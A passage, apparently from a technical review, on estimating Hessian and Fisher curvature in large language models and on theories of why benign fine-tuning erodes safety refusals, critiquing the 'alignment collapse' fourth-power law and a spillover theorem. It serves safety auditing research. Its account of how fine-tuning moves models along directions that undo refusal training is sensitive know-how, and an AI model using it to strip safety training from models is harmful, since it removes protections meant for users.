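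Rounding may explain the failure at 10⁻⁵. A shift of length ε spread evenly over P parameters moves each one by about ε/√P, which here is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near 0.02, a typical weight size, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so many weights would round back to their old values. In a model with 120 billion parameters, even a step of 10⁻⁴ would cause this problem, because each parameter would typically move by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. It is safer to try several step sizes on each model and look for a range over which the spectrum stays the same. For Pythia-1.4B, the spectrum was fairly consistent between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

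The step size also affects what a finite difference measures, because the result is the average curvature between the two points. For example, the loss ½x² − 0.00001 cos(1000x) is a smooth valley with tiny ripples, and its curvature at x = 0 is 11. A finite difference gives 10.98 with a step of 0.0001, but 0.95 with a step of 0.1, because the larger step averages out the ripples. The larger step might be more useful for an audit, since fine-tuning also moves the parameters a finite distance. Two readings are comparable only if they use the same step.

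### From products to a spectrum

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the whole spectrum from repeated products. Its core is the Lanczos recurrence, a method from 1950 that builds a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of the large one. The steps are:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1. Call it q₁. On average, it contains an equal share of every eigenvector.
2. Compute Hq₁, and record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁, the curvature along q₁.
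3. Subtract α₁q₁ from the product, which leaves a vector at right angles to q₁. Record its length, β₁, and rescale it to length 1 to get q₂.
4. Continue in the same way for m steps. At each step, compute Hqₖ, record αₖ, subtract the parts that lie along qₖ and qₖ₋₁, and record the length βₖ of what is left.
5. Write the α values along the diagonal of an m × m matrix, the β values just above and below it, and zeros everywhere else. Compute this matrix's eigenvalues (the Ritz values) and eigenvectors.
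6. Treat each Ritz value as the representative of a group of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The square of the first entry of its eigenvector is its weight, an estimate of the share of all eigenvalues that belong to the group.
7. Repeat from new random vectors, called probes, and average the results.

For the two-parameter loss, let q₁ be (1, 0). Then Hq₁ is (50, 49), so α₁ is 50, β₁ is 49 and q₂ is (0, 1). The second step gives α₂ = 50. The small matrix has rows (50, 49) and (49, 50), and its eigenvalues are 99 and 1, each with a weight of one half. Two steps recover the exact spectrum because the loss has only two parameters. Stopping after one step would give a single Ritz value of 50, the average of the two eigenvalues, which isn't close to either of them.

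The starting vector doesn't have to be random. Meterez et al. and Podorozhny also start from the gradient, so the weights measure how much of the gradient lies in each range of curvature. An auditor could start from a fine-tuning update. The weights would then measure how much of the update lies in directions where the safety loss curves sharply, and α₁ would be the curvature along the update.

### Why the extremes come first

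Each product magnifies the part of a vector that lies along sharp directions. Suppose a model has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 70 billion eigenvalues of about 1. About one 70-billionth of a random vector's squared length lies along the sharp direction. Each product multiplies that share by a million relative to the rest, so after two products it makes up over 90% of the squared length. The Lanczos recurrence uses these products to find large positive and large negative eigenvalues quickly. Podorozhny uses 96 steps to estimate the extreme eigenvalues of networks with up to 91 million parameters.

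Smaller eigenvalues take more steps to resolve. Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, which is one hundredth for 10 steps and one ten-thousandth for 100. If the Hessian has large eigenvalues of both signs, the recurrence has to resolve both ends of the spectrum first, which roughly halves the effective number of steps.

*Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru, 2021) proves an error bound that holds for any symmetric matrix. The bound guarantees that about 1,200 steps are enough to place the eigenvalues with an average error below 1% of the distance between the smallest and the largest. For 100 steps the bound is 12% of that range, and for 10 steps it is wider than the whole range. Isolated outliers often converge much sooner than this worst case, but even an error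 of 1% of the range is larger than almost every eigenvalue in the bulk of a typical network's spectrum.

In Granziol's 10-step run on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using a quarter of WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles), the ten Ritz values ranged from −82,222 to 21,408. The value at 0.0145 had a weight that rounded to 1.0000. The other nine weights add up to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, equivalent to roughly 50 of the 70 billion eigenvalues. In a run on news text, the value that represented the bulk was 0.000001. Chen and colleagues show that, apart from sampling error, the estimated share of eigenvalues below any threshold can be wrong by up to the largest weight, so an estimate with a weight of 1.0000 does not constrain the shape of the bulk.

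The method is very accurate when it runs enough steps for the detail required. Ghorbani and colleagues tested it on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough for an exact calculation. With 90 steps and 10 probes, the total area between the estimated and exact density curves was 0.0012, where each curve encloses an area of 1. They smoothed both curves with a bell curve about 0.003 wide, so the test doesn't cover finer detail. The method was slow on larger networks because every product used the whole training set. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a single probe took about half as long as training the network.

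Extra probes improve the estimate less than extra steps do. In a large model, each Ritz value in the bulk represents millions of eigenvalues, so random differences average out, and Meterez and colleagues found one probe sufficient. One probe can also locate a single outlier well, but the outlier's weight isn't averaged in this way and depends on how much of the probe happened to lie along its eigenvector. An auditor who wants to count outliers from their weights therefore needs several probes.

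Podorozhny handles the blur by treating every direction whose eigenvalue is smaller than 0.1% of the largest as flat. An audit could do the same and report how much of the spectrum, or of an update, lies outside the flat directions. This would be more honest than reporting a value for the bulk that changes from run to run.

### Rounding errors and storage

In exact arithmetic, each new Lanczos vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones. Rounding errors gradually break this, and the recurrence starts to repeat earlier directions, which adds false copies of real eigenvalues, known as ghosts, to the spectrum. Granziol found several ghosts after 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and recommends fewer than 20 steps unless the earlier vectors are available to correct the error.

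Re-orthogonalisation preserves accuracy by subtracting from each new vector any part that lies along the earlier ones, so all of those vectors must stay in memory. For their 1,200-step runs on a model with 168 million parameters in total, Meterez and colleagues stored about 750 GB of vectors across 16 GPUs. Without this correction, accuracy started to fall at around 100 steps.

Sixteen-bit storage would halve the memory, but the evidence on its accuracy conflicts. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy when they stored the vectors in 16 bits. Granziol and Juarev found only minimal differences between 16-bit and 32-bit storage on Pythia-160M, apart from slightly broader outliers at a step size of 10⁻³. The results may differ because Meterez and colleagues wanted to resolve the far tail, while Granziol and Juarev mainly looked for outliers.

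Ghost eigenvalues distort a count of outliers more than they distort the broad shape of the spectrum. Chen and colleagues note that Papyan and other practitioners get usable density estimates without re-orthogonalisation. Weights can help to identify some of the ghosts. In one comparison, Granziol found an extra outlier with a weight of 10⁻²⁷. A single eigenvalue in a 1.5-billion-parameter model should have a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an auditor can safely ignore an outlier with a weight as small as 10⁻²⁷.

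### The cost for a 32-billion-parameter model

At 22 seconds per product, 10 probes of 100 steps take a total of 22,000 seconds, or about 6 hours on eight GPUs. The rest of the recurrence added 1.3% to 1.8% overhead in Granziol and Juarev's tests. If one probe is enough, the time falls to 37 minutes. One probe requires 200 gradient computations, as many as the 200-step LoRA run described earlier, but on larger batches.

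Memory is the tighter limit. One hundred vectors with 32 billion entries each take 6.4 TB in a 16-bit format, ten times the combined memory of eight 80 GB GPUs. A probe's vectors can be deleted before the next probe starts, so memory use grows with the number of steps but not the number of probes. A 1,200-step run, as long as those of Meterez and colleagues, would need 77 TB. An auditor can move vectors to system memory or disk, which is slower, or settle for fewer steps.

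The time also depends on how much text each product covers. The 22-second test used 80 sequences, or about 82,000 tokens if each had 1,024, as in the other timings. Meterez and colleagues used 10 million tokens per product. At that size, each product on the 32-billion-parameter model would take about 45 minutes, and 100 steps would take more than three days. A safety loss takes less time to measure, because 300 harmful requests with answers might total 75,000 tokens. However, a small sample can inflate the largest eigenvalues, as it did in the measurements on Pythia-70M. For Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev found no meaningful change when they used 30 times as much of its training text. But their smaller sample already had 1,000 examples, so the result is weak evidence about samples of a few hundred short prompts.

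### The spectrum of a 120-billion-parameter model

Granziol and Juarev also estimated a spectrum for the 120-billion-parameter model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. They used 10 Lanczos steps, sequences of only 64 tokens from WikiText and a step size of 10⁻⁴. They could not re-orthogonalise because of memory limits. The spectrum contained extremely large negative eigenvalues, meaning directions in which the loss curves steeply downwards.

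Granziol and Juarev suggest that the model had not memorised this text, and that this might help explain why language models make things up. The evidence for that is thin. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, and they lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with other amounts of text. They call the plot "only indicative". By the rule of thumb above, 10 steps resolve little below a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, and the step size may have been small enough for many shifts to be lost in rounding. The run shows that the products are feasible at this size, but it would be a poor basis for a safety threshold.

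The choice of text could also have produced the negative eigenvalues. In Granziol's earlier tests on Pythia-12B, using a larger sample eliminated the negative eigenvalues when the text came from the model's training data, but they remained large on a data set from outside it. Harmful requests paired with refusals may be equally unlike the training data of a model that had a different kind of safety training. A strange spectrum on such data might reflect that mismatch rather than brittle safety training.

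### Approximations that treat layers separately

A block-diagonal approximation takes less compute because it keeps only the Hessian entries that connect parameters within the same block, such as one layer, and sets the rest to zero. K-FAC, which Goodfire used in the experiments on memorised text, also approximates each block by combining two much smaller matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the block from 280 trillion entries to 34 million.

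Granziol and Juarev tested the first simplification on Qwen-0.6B with its 28 layers as blocks. They multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector v. Then, for each layer, they set the entries of v outside that layer to zero and multiplied again. If layers didn't interact, the two results would agree within the layer. Instead, the relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity averaged 0.31 (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). The approximation was barely better than replacing the product with zeros, which would give a relative error of 1.

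The relative error and the cosine are consistent with each other. With a random vector, the contribution of a layer's own parameters is on average at right angles to that of the other layers, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of the two numbers should add up to about 1. Here they add up to 0.98. The two numbers also imply that the Hessian block linking two different layers is typically about half as strong as the block within one layer.

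The result was worse for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model that Granziol and Juarev had fine-tuned on programming problems. The relative error averaged 1.21 and the cosine 0.004, although the last layer did much better. They conclude that different layers are strongly coupled, but the squares of the error and the cosine add up to 1.47, which coupling alone can't easily explain. The products were also very small, typically about 0.004 per layer. Granziol and Juarev estimate that bfloat16 arithmetic causes errors of around 0.01, and they fine-tuned this model in mixed precision. Numerical noise may therefore account for much of the apparent failure, which makes the Qwen result more reliable.

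The Qwen result can be reconciled with the nearly block-diagonal Hessians described earlier, because those blocks were much smaller, typically one row of a weight matrix. Most of the entries within a layer lie outside such blocks, and a very large number of small entries can add up when they multiply a random vector.

Neither experiment tested K-FAC itself. K-FAC usually approximates the Fisher matrix, whose cross-layer links could be weaker than those of the full Hessian. K-FAC worked well enough for Goodfire to separate memorised text from shared computation. It could be adequate for sorting directions into sharp and flat but too crude to measure how sharp they are.

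### What the sharpest block says about the whole

Guo and colleagues estimate the empirical Fisher matrix behind their sharpness measure block by block. This ignores the links between blocks but still gives a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix.

The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix F is the maximum of vᵀFv over all vectors v of length 1. The largest eigenvalue of one block is the maximum over only those vectors that are zero outside the block, so it can't be greater than the largest eigenvalue of F. The same argument works for the Hessian.

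The bound can be loose. In the two-parameter loss, if each parameter is its own block, both blocks have an eigenvalue of 50, while the full matrix has a sharpness of 99. When a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, as with the Fisher matrix, its largest eigenvalue is at most the sum of its blocks' largest eigenvalues, which is 100 here. With 28 blocks, the full matrix could therefore be up to 28 times as sharp as its sharpest block.

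A high reading from one block is evidence that the full matrix has a sharp direction, but a low reading doesn't rule one out. Block readings can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A has two blocks, each with a sharpness of 50, and no link between them, while model B has two blocks, each with a sharpness of 40, and a link of 39. Model A looks sharper block by block, but its full sharpness is 50 and model B's is 79.

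### Projected Fisher matrices

Shortening the gradients before building the Fisher matrix also saves memory. Multiplying each gradient by the same random matrix can reduce billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving lengths and angles. With 10,000 numbers left, the length of a gradient typically changes by less than 1%. The shortened gradients retain information about links between layers, because each new number combines entries from the whole model.

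Springer and colleagues call the full Fisher matrix intractable for models with billions of parameters and use a projected version. They compute gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a data set of questions and answers with safety labels. Because the answers are fixed, the result is an empirical Fisher matrix.

A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, however many parameters the model has. Springer and colleagues want to test whether the Fisher matrix is low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for nearly all of its curvature. The limit of 100 is no evidence for this, because it comes from the sample size. The useful evidence is how quickly the eigenvalues fall and whether the pattern stays the same with several hundred or several thousand answers.

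### Critical sharpness

Critical sharpness measures how far the model can move along a training update before the loss rises above its starting value. Kalra and colleagues define it as 2/η_c, where the critical learning rate η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next update would increase the loss.

The method doubles or halves the learning rate until the loss crosses its starting value, then narrows the interval by bisection. This usually takes 5 to 6 forward passes, in which the model processes the data without computing a gradient. The first search can take more if the initial guess is poor. The method doesn't need second derivatives, so it works with FlashAttention and standard training software. A relative version takes the update from one loss and checks for a rise in another.

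For a quadratic loss and plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared length of the gradient along each eigenvector, so it cannot exceed the sharpness. If the model in the two-parameter loss starts 0.1 away from the minimum along the sharp direction, the gradient has a length of 9.9. The loss returns to its starting value when the learning rate reaches 0.0202, which gives a critical sharpness of 99. If the model starts 0.1 away along the flat direction, the critical sharpness is 1. At the minimum, the gradient is zero, so there is no update to test.

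In networks of about 100 million parameters, critical sharpness rose and fell with the preconditioned sharpness during training. The match was weaker in a small image classifier trained on the full data set at every step. Its sharpness rose steadily, but its critical sharpness stayed nearly constant before jumping, so monitoring critical sharpness alone would have missed the early rise. Earlier work by Kalra and Barkeshli found critical learning rates as high as 40 divided by the sharpness, which corresponds to a critical sharpness of one-twentieth of the sharpness.

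Measuring critical sharpness takes 5 to 6 forward passes, which is about as much compute as one finite-difference product, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass. That product would give the directional curvature along the same update. Critical sharpness takes much less compute than a Lanczos run with hundreds of products, but it provides much less information.

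Measuring a downloaded model takes extra compute if the optimiser state is missing. Kalra and colleagues applied their method to the public weights of OLMo-2 7B, but they did not have the internal state of the Adam optimiser, which determines the update direction. They rebuilt this state by computing gradients for 100 steps without changing the model, then averaged their measurements over another 100 steps. Including the searches, both stages together take about as much compute as 200 Hessian-vector products on batches of the same size. Using the plain gradient would avoid the first 100 steps, but it would test a different direction.

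### The methods side by side

The costs below exclude the time needed to choose a step size or check that the result is stable.

| Method | Cost | What it measures | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product by automatic differentiation | About two gradient computations, plus extra memory | How the gradient changes along one direction | Rounding only, but often incompatible with fast attention routines |
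| Product by finite differences | Two gradient computations; about 22 seconds for 32 billion parameters on eight GPUs | The same, averaged over a short distance | Outliers disappeared outside steps of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ on Pythia-160M |
| Lanczos, 10 steps, no stored vectors | 20 gradient computations | The most extreme eigenvalues | The bulk can collapse to one value; ghosts appear if the run is much longer |
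| Stochastic Lanczos quadrature, 100 steps, all vectors stored | 200 gradient computations per probe; 6.4 TB for 32 billion parameters | Outliers and the broad shape of the spectrum | Eigenvalues below about 1/10,000 of the largest stay blurred |
| Block-diagonal approximation, including K-FAC | Far less memory than the full matrix | Curvature within each layer | Relative error 0.94 and cosine 0.31 on Qwen-0.6B for layer blocks; K-FAC itself untested |
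| Largest Fisher eigenvalue of one block | Depends on the block's size | A lower bound on the sharpness of the full matrix | Even the sharpest block can be too low by a factor of up to the number of blocks |
| Projected Fisher matrix | One gradient per example | The main Fisher eigenvalues on those examples | No more non-zero eigenvalues than examples |
| Critical sharpness | 5 to 6 forward passes once the update is known | Curvature along one update | Has been up to 20 times lower than the sharpness |

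## Theory: when curvature makes fine-tuning undo safety training

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning moves a model along the sharp directions of its safety loss, even when the fine-tuning gradient initially points elsewhere, because the path of fine-tuning bends. A model with two parameters shows that this can happen. A small change to the same model shows that collapse is not inevitable under the paper's three conditions, contrary to their claim.

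### Why a random update should be harmless

Springer and colleagues estimate the rise in safety loss from an update d as ½ dᵀFd, where F is a safety Fisher matrix. This assumes the released model is already ideal, so any change counts as damage, even one that makes the model refuse more. For example, if the desired refusal rate is 95%, a rise to 99% adds 0.04 to the loss.

Suppose the update has length η and points in a random direction in a space of n parameters. The expected rise in the loss is

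(η² / 2n) × (the sum of the eigenvalues of F),

which is half the squared length times the average eigenvalue. The earlier example with a billion parameters had a single sharp direction, but a random update does little even when there are many. If 1,000 directions each have a curvature of 100 in a model with 8 billion parameters, a random update of length 1 adds only about 0.000006 to the loss.

Real fine-tuning does much more damage than this, so its updates can't behave like random ones. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. They attribute the gap between the calculation and real fine-tuning to the calculation's assumptions that updates have no structure and that F stays the same throughout training.

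In the simplest explanation, the fine-tuning gradient points partly along the sharp directions from the start. The distance moved along them then grows in proportion to training time, and the safety loss grows with the square of that distance. Springer and colleagues accept that this happens with some data, but their theory is about the less obvious case in which the gradient starts out almost at right angles to every sharp direction.

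### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory needs quantities from two different losses. F describes the safety loss, while g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, all measured at the released model. P is the projection that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the k sharpest directions of F. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The k largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to no more than a small number ε.
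2. **Initial orthogonality.** The part of the gradient in the sharp directions, Pg, has a length of at most ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The vector F^½PHg has a length of at least γ, which is greater than zero.

The vector Hg is the rate at which the fine-tuning gradient g changes as the model moves along g. Multiplying by F^½ scales each component of Hg by the square root of the safety curvature in that direction, so a change towards a direction of high safety curvature gets more weight than an equal change towards one of low curvature.

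Hg appears because of the way a path curves. The theory uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For small t, the update is

d(t) ≈ −t g + ½ t² Hg.

The first term is the initial direction of training, and the second is how the path curves away from it. If g has no component in the sharp directions but Hg does, the model drifts into them, slowly at first and then faster.

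Fisher measurements by Springer and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues give some support to the low-rank part of the condition. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, as its title indicates, questions whether safety has its own region of parameter space. If other skills depend on the same directions as safety, sensitivity could still be low-rank, since that requires only that the safety loss be sharp in few directions. But initial orthogonality would be less likely, because ordinary fine-tuning would tend to push on the shared directions from the first step.

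### A bend in two dimensions

Let the safety loss be ½ · 100 · y² and the fine-tuning loss be x + cxy, with the released model at x = y = 0. The safety loss is a straight valley whose floor runs along the x-axis. Its Hessian has eigenvalues of 100 in the y direction and 0 in the x direction.

The fine-tuning gradient is (1 + cy, cx). At the start this is (1, 0), which points along the valley floor and has exactly zero overlap with the sharp direction. Training lowers x to about −t after time t. The gradient's y component is then about −ct, so gradient descent increases y. Integrating over time gives y ≈ ½ct².

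With c = 0.5, y is about 0.01 at time 0.2, and the safety loss is 0.005. At time 0.4, y is about 0.04 and the safety loss is 0.08, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. With c = 0, the gradient never turns, so y and the safety loss stay at zero.

Both cases have the same safety spectrum but differ in c, which belongs to the customer's loss. Even an auditor who measured every eigenvalue of the safety loss perfectly could not tell which fine-tuning run would do harm.

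### Where the bend comes from

The number c was simply put into that example, but a bend can also arise when training examples compete. Suppose a customer has two examples, and the fine-tuning loss is

½(2x + y + 1)² + ½(x − y + 1)².

At the origin, the first example's gradient is (2, 1) and the second's is (1, −1). Their sum is (3, 0), which again has no y component. But the first example's error shrinks twice as fast as the second's, so the y components of the two gradients soon stop cancelling. Hg is (15, 3), and its y component, 3, is the coupling before the weighting by F^½. Training ends at x = −2/3 and y = 1/3, where both examples fit exactly. With the same safety loss as before, the damage is 5.6.

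It is therefore only weakly reassuring if the total gradient starts out orthogonal to the sharp direction. Each of the two examples had a gradient component along that direction from the start, and an auditor would have seen this by looking at their gradients separately.

Curvature coupling may also explain a result from Guo and colleagues. They chose benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and fine-tuning on these broke refusal about as badly as fine-tuning on random examples. They conclude that gradient conflict is not necessary for collapse. However, even the least conflicting examples may still conflict slightly with safety, which could also explain the result.

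### The fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues derive their main result from two theorems. The first shows that moving into the sharp directions raises the safety loss by at least ½‖F^½Pd‖², minus an error of at most a constant times ‖d‖³. The second bounds how quickly this movement happens, showing that ‖F^½Pd‖ is at least ½γt², minus a term proportional to εt for the initial overlap and an error of order t³.

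If the overlap and the errors are negligible, substituting the second result into the first gives a safety loss of at least

½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

In the toy model with c = 0.5, F^½ multiplies the y direction by 10, so γ is 5. At time 0.2 the formula gives 25 × 0.0016 / 8 = 0.005, which matches the direct calculation.

The paper's main text instead states that damage grows as λγ²t⁴. This counts the sharpness twice, because γ already includes F^½. Raising the toy model's sharpness from 100 to 400 quadruples both γ² and the safety loss at any given time, so γ²t⁴ scales correctly, while λγ²t⁴ grows 16-fold. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴. In an audit, doubling the safety sharpness therefore doubles the predicted damage rather than quadrupling it.

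The overlap term also limits when the law can apply. If the toy model's fine-tuning loss has an added slope of 0.05 along y, then y is about −0.05t + 0.25t². The model drifts one way, returns to the valley floor at time 0.2, then moves off in the other direction. The safety loss at time 0.2 is almost zero, compared with 0.005 without the slope. Springer and colleagues state the law for all times from zero up to some limit, but with any initial overlap it can hold only after the movement from the bend exceeds the initial drift.

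The most serious gap in the proof is the cubic error. Along the path, ‖d‖ is roughly proportional to t, so the theorem on safety loss allows an error of order t³. The appendix subtracts this error from a term of order t⁴ and concludes that the remainder is of order t⁴. That conclusion doesn't follow, because t³ is larger than t⁴ at small t and the error could cancel the whole term. A second appendix weakens the assumption that the model already answers ideally, but it keeps the same cubic error. The toy model fit the t⁴ law only because its safety loss is exactly quadratic, so it has no cubic term.

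### A valley with a curved floor

If we change the safety loss to ½ · 100 · (y − x²/4)² and leave the fine-tuning loss as x + 0.5xy, the valley floor becomes the curve y = x²/4. The quantities in the condition are the same at the origin as before. The eigenvalues are still 100 and 0, the initial overlap is still zero, and γ is still 5.

But fine-tuning now follows the valley floor. Its path is x ≈ −t and y ≈ t²/4, which is almost the same curve as y = x²/4. The safety loss grows with the eighth power of time, and at time 0.4 it is 0.000008, about 10,000 times smaller than in the straight valley.

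This example also satisfies the assumption that the released model is already ideal. A model that outputs a number with mean 10(y − x²/4) and Gaussian noise of variance 1 has exactly this safety loss. The fourth-power law is therefore false as the main text states it. The theorem on drift is still correct, because y does grow as t²/4, but the inference from drift to damage fails.

Conversely, fine-tuning can do damage when the coupling is zero. If the valley floor is curved and c = 0, fine-tuning moves in a straight line while the valley curves away from it, and the damage is as large as in the original example.

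| Safety valley | Fine-tuning path | γ | ½ dᵀFd at time 0.4, with F from the start | Actual safety loss at time 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight (c = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight | Bends (c = 0.5) | 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Curved | Straight (c = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Curved | Bends (c = 0.5) | 5 | 0.08 | 0.000008 |

All four cases start with the same safety spectrum. Even the Fisher estimate for the actual update is far too low in one curved valley and far too high in the other.

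Expanding the model's outputs along the path, instead of its loss, supplies the missing term. If the initial overlap is exactly zero, the safety loss for small t is approximately

(t⁴/8) ‖a + b‖².

Here the vector a, which has length γ, is the effect of the path's bend on the outputs. The vector b is the effect of the valley's own bend, and it equals the second derivative of the outputs along the fine-tuning gradient. In the example with Gaussian noise, a is 5 and b is −5, so they cancel. If the valley curved the other way, b would be +5 and the damage would be four times that in the straight valley.

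Springer and colleagues consider a changing Fisher matrix in an appendix. They allow the sharp directions to rotate during fine-tuning and bound the effect by a constant ρ, which increases with how fast F changes. The fourth-power law then holds only if γ is greater than ρ. In the curved valley with c = 0.5, their bound gives a ρ of about 10 and γ is 5, so the appendix correctly excludes this case. When ε is zero, this requirement also stops b from cancelling a, so the law holds despite the gap in the proof.

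That is a substantial extra condition, although the main text describes the effect of rotation as a minor correction. The theory predicts collapse only when the fine-tuning path bends faster than the safety valley can turn with it. Springer and colleagues measure neither γ nor ρ in a language model, so their results don't show how often this happens. Guo and colleagues found that the measured safety sharpness of one module in the final layer rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. Some of that rise may reflect less confident refusals, and a change in size is not a rotation, but the result is hard to reconcile with an F that barely changes.

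There is also no particular reason to expect a valley to curve along the path that fine-tuning on a customer's data takes. Exact cancellation like that in the example should be rare in a space with billions of dimensions. The curved valley shows that curvature coupling doesn't always cause damage, but it doesn't show that such damage is unlikely.

### Fine-tuning spillover

A different theory leads to a similar warning without relying on a bend. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study how fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's outputs on unrelated inputs. They define this spillover as half the average squared change in output over a chosen population of inputs, which for a safety audit would be harmful requests.

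The analysis applies to the lazy regime, where the parameters move so little that the outputs change almost linearly with them. Each fine-tuning example has a set of directions in parameter space that change the model's output on that example. Together, these directions span the fine-tuning tangent space, and gradient descent from the released model stays almost entirely inside it.

The other ingredient is the population tangent kernel K, the average of JᵀJ over the population, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. For squared loss, K is the Fisher matrix of a model whose outputs have Gaussian noise of variance 1, so spillover is approximately ½ dᵀKd. Springer and colleagues use the same formula for safety loss. The two theories differ in their arguments that d must have a harmful component.

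In a linear model the argument takes three steps:

1. Fitting the new examples requires changing the outputs by the initial errors, r. If σ is the largest factor by which a parameter change can alter those outputs, the update must have a length of at least ‖r‖/σ.
2. Gradient descent finds the shortest update that fits the examples, and this lies in the fine-tuning tangent space.
3. Let ω² be the smallest curvature of K along any direction in that space. The spillover is then at least ½ω²‖r‖²/σ².

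Awasthi and colleagues call ω the tangent-space overlap. If ω is positive, moving in any direction within the tangent space changes the outputs on the other population, so spillover is unavoidable.

For a non-linear model, their theorem gives the same bound up to a constant if the errors to be corrected are small enough. The proof must account for the curvature of the outputs and the slow rotation of the tangent space. Both effects are of higher order in the size of the edit than the main term, so they become negligible for small edits. This step fails in the fourth-power law, where the error is of lower order than the term it is supposed to correct.

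The theorem also explains why keeping the parameters close to their starting values may not prevent spillover. Fitting the examples requires some minimum movement, and a penalty on distance doesn't necessarily change the direction of that movement. A penalty strong enough to prevent the model from fitting the examples would reduce spillover, but the customer wouldn't get the model they wanted.

### Tests of the spillover theory

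Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model and on a small network with one attention layer. They trained each on 5,000 inputs from two populations, A and B, then changed the labels of a few inputs from A and fine-tuned on them. The inputs in each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the team varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. They averaged each result over 40 trials.

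With 32 fine-tuning examples, the linear model's average squared change on population B rose from 0.0026 when no directions were shared to 0.1555 when all six were. The attention network's rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. Penalising distance from the starting parameters reduced movement substantially, but spillover remained large when the overlap was high.

The experimenters also tested whether spillover depends on how close the two populations are. They kept the means the same and increased the spread of population B, which put its inputs farther from those in A, and spillover grew. This is weaker evidence against the role of proximity than it seems, because inputs with a larger spread amplify the effect of any change in the weights. In a linear model, quadrupling the variance of B quadruples the spillover from the same update.

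Neither model resembles a chat model with safety training, and Awasthi and colleagues call for more detailed experiments on real language models. The theorem also uses squared loss, whereas language models train on the logarithm of token probabilities.

The assumption of a lazy regime has more support. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that fine-tuning with an explicit penalty on distance from the starting point becomes equivalent to learning with a fixed tangent kernel. This result applies to fine-tuning that stays near that point, but the 11.2-fold change in safety sharpness suggests that some benign fine-tuning doesn't.

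### A conflict between the two theories

The spillover bound depends on the smallest curvature in the whole fine-tuning tangent space, so a single harmless direction in that space reduces the bound to zero. In the case with two competing training examples, the tangent space is the entire plane, which includes the flat x direction. This makes ω zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even though the damage was 5.6.

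In a language model, this conflicts with low-rank sensitivity. If only k eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix matter, any tangent space with more than k dimensions contains a direction in which the safety loss is almost flat. A hundred training examples with 100 answer tokens each give 10,000 positions, and the model scores every token in its vocabulary at each position, so the tangent space could easily have more than k dimensions. The spillover theorem is therefore strongest when the safety loss is sharp in many directions, but Springer and colleagues assume that it is sharp in only a few.

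Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound weakens as the number of examples grows, and that the smallest curvature can be tiny even when the average overlap is not. They also compute a broader measure, the fraction of the kernel's total curvature that falls in the tangent space. An average like this would be more useful in an audit than the worst case, but without the bound's guarantee.

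### From small changes in scores to sudden collapse

Neither theory tracks whether the model refuses. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) uses a tangent kernel to follow the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, called the alignment score. Unlike the loss used by Springer and colleagues, this score can rise as well as fall.

Their formula multiplies the effect of each small change in the model's token scores by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer will turn out to be aligned, given the text so far. Suppose a model refuses with probability 99% and fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1 per unit of time. The probability of refusal falls to 97% after one unit, 93% after two, 83% after three, 64% after four and 40% after five. The log-odds fall at a constant rate, but p(1 − p) rises from 0.01 to about 0.25 as the model becomes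 less certain.

Springer and colleagues present the fourth-power law as an explanation for the sudden collapse in experiments. A constant push on the log-odds produces a similar pattern with no bend in the path, so a sudden drop in refusals isn't evidence of curvature coupling. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to record the log-odds or the safety loss early in fine-tuning and check how it grows with time.

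Huang and colleagues split the effect of supervised fine-tuning into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers. The rebound arises because training raises the probability of the target tokens and lowers that of the tokens the model currently prefers. In the simplest version of the theory, where training on a token affects only that token's score, the rebound against an aligned model is proportional to p times the sum of the squared probabilities of its aligned tokens. That sum is 1 if every refusal begins with the same word, and 0.1 if refusals begin with ten different words equally often.

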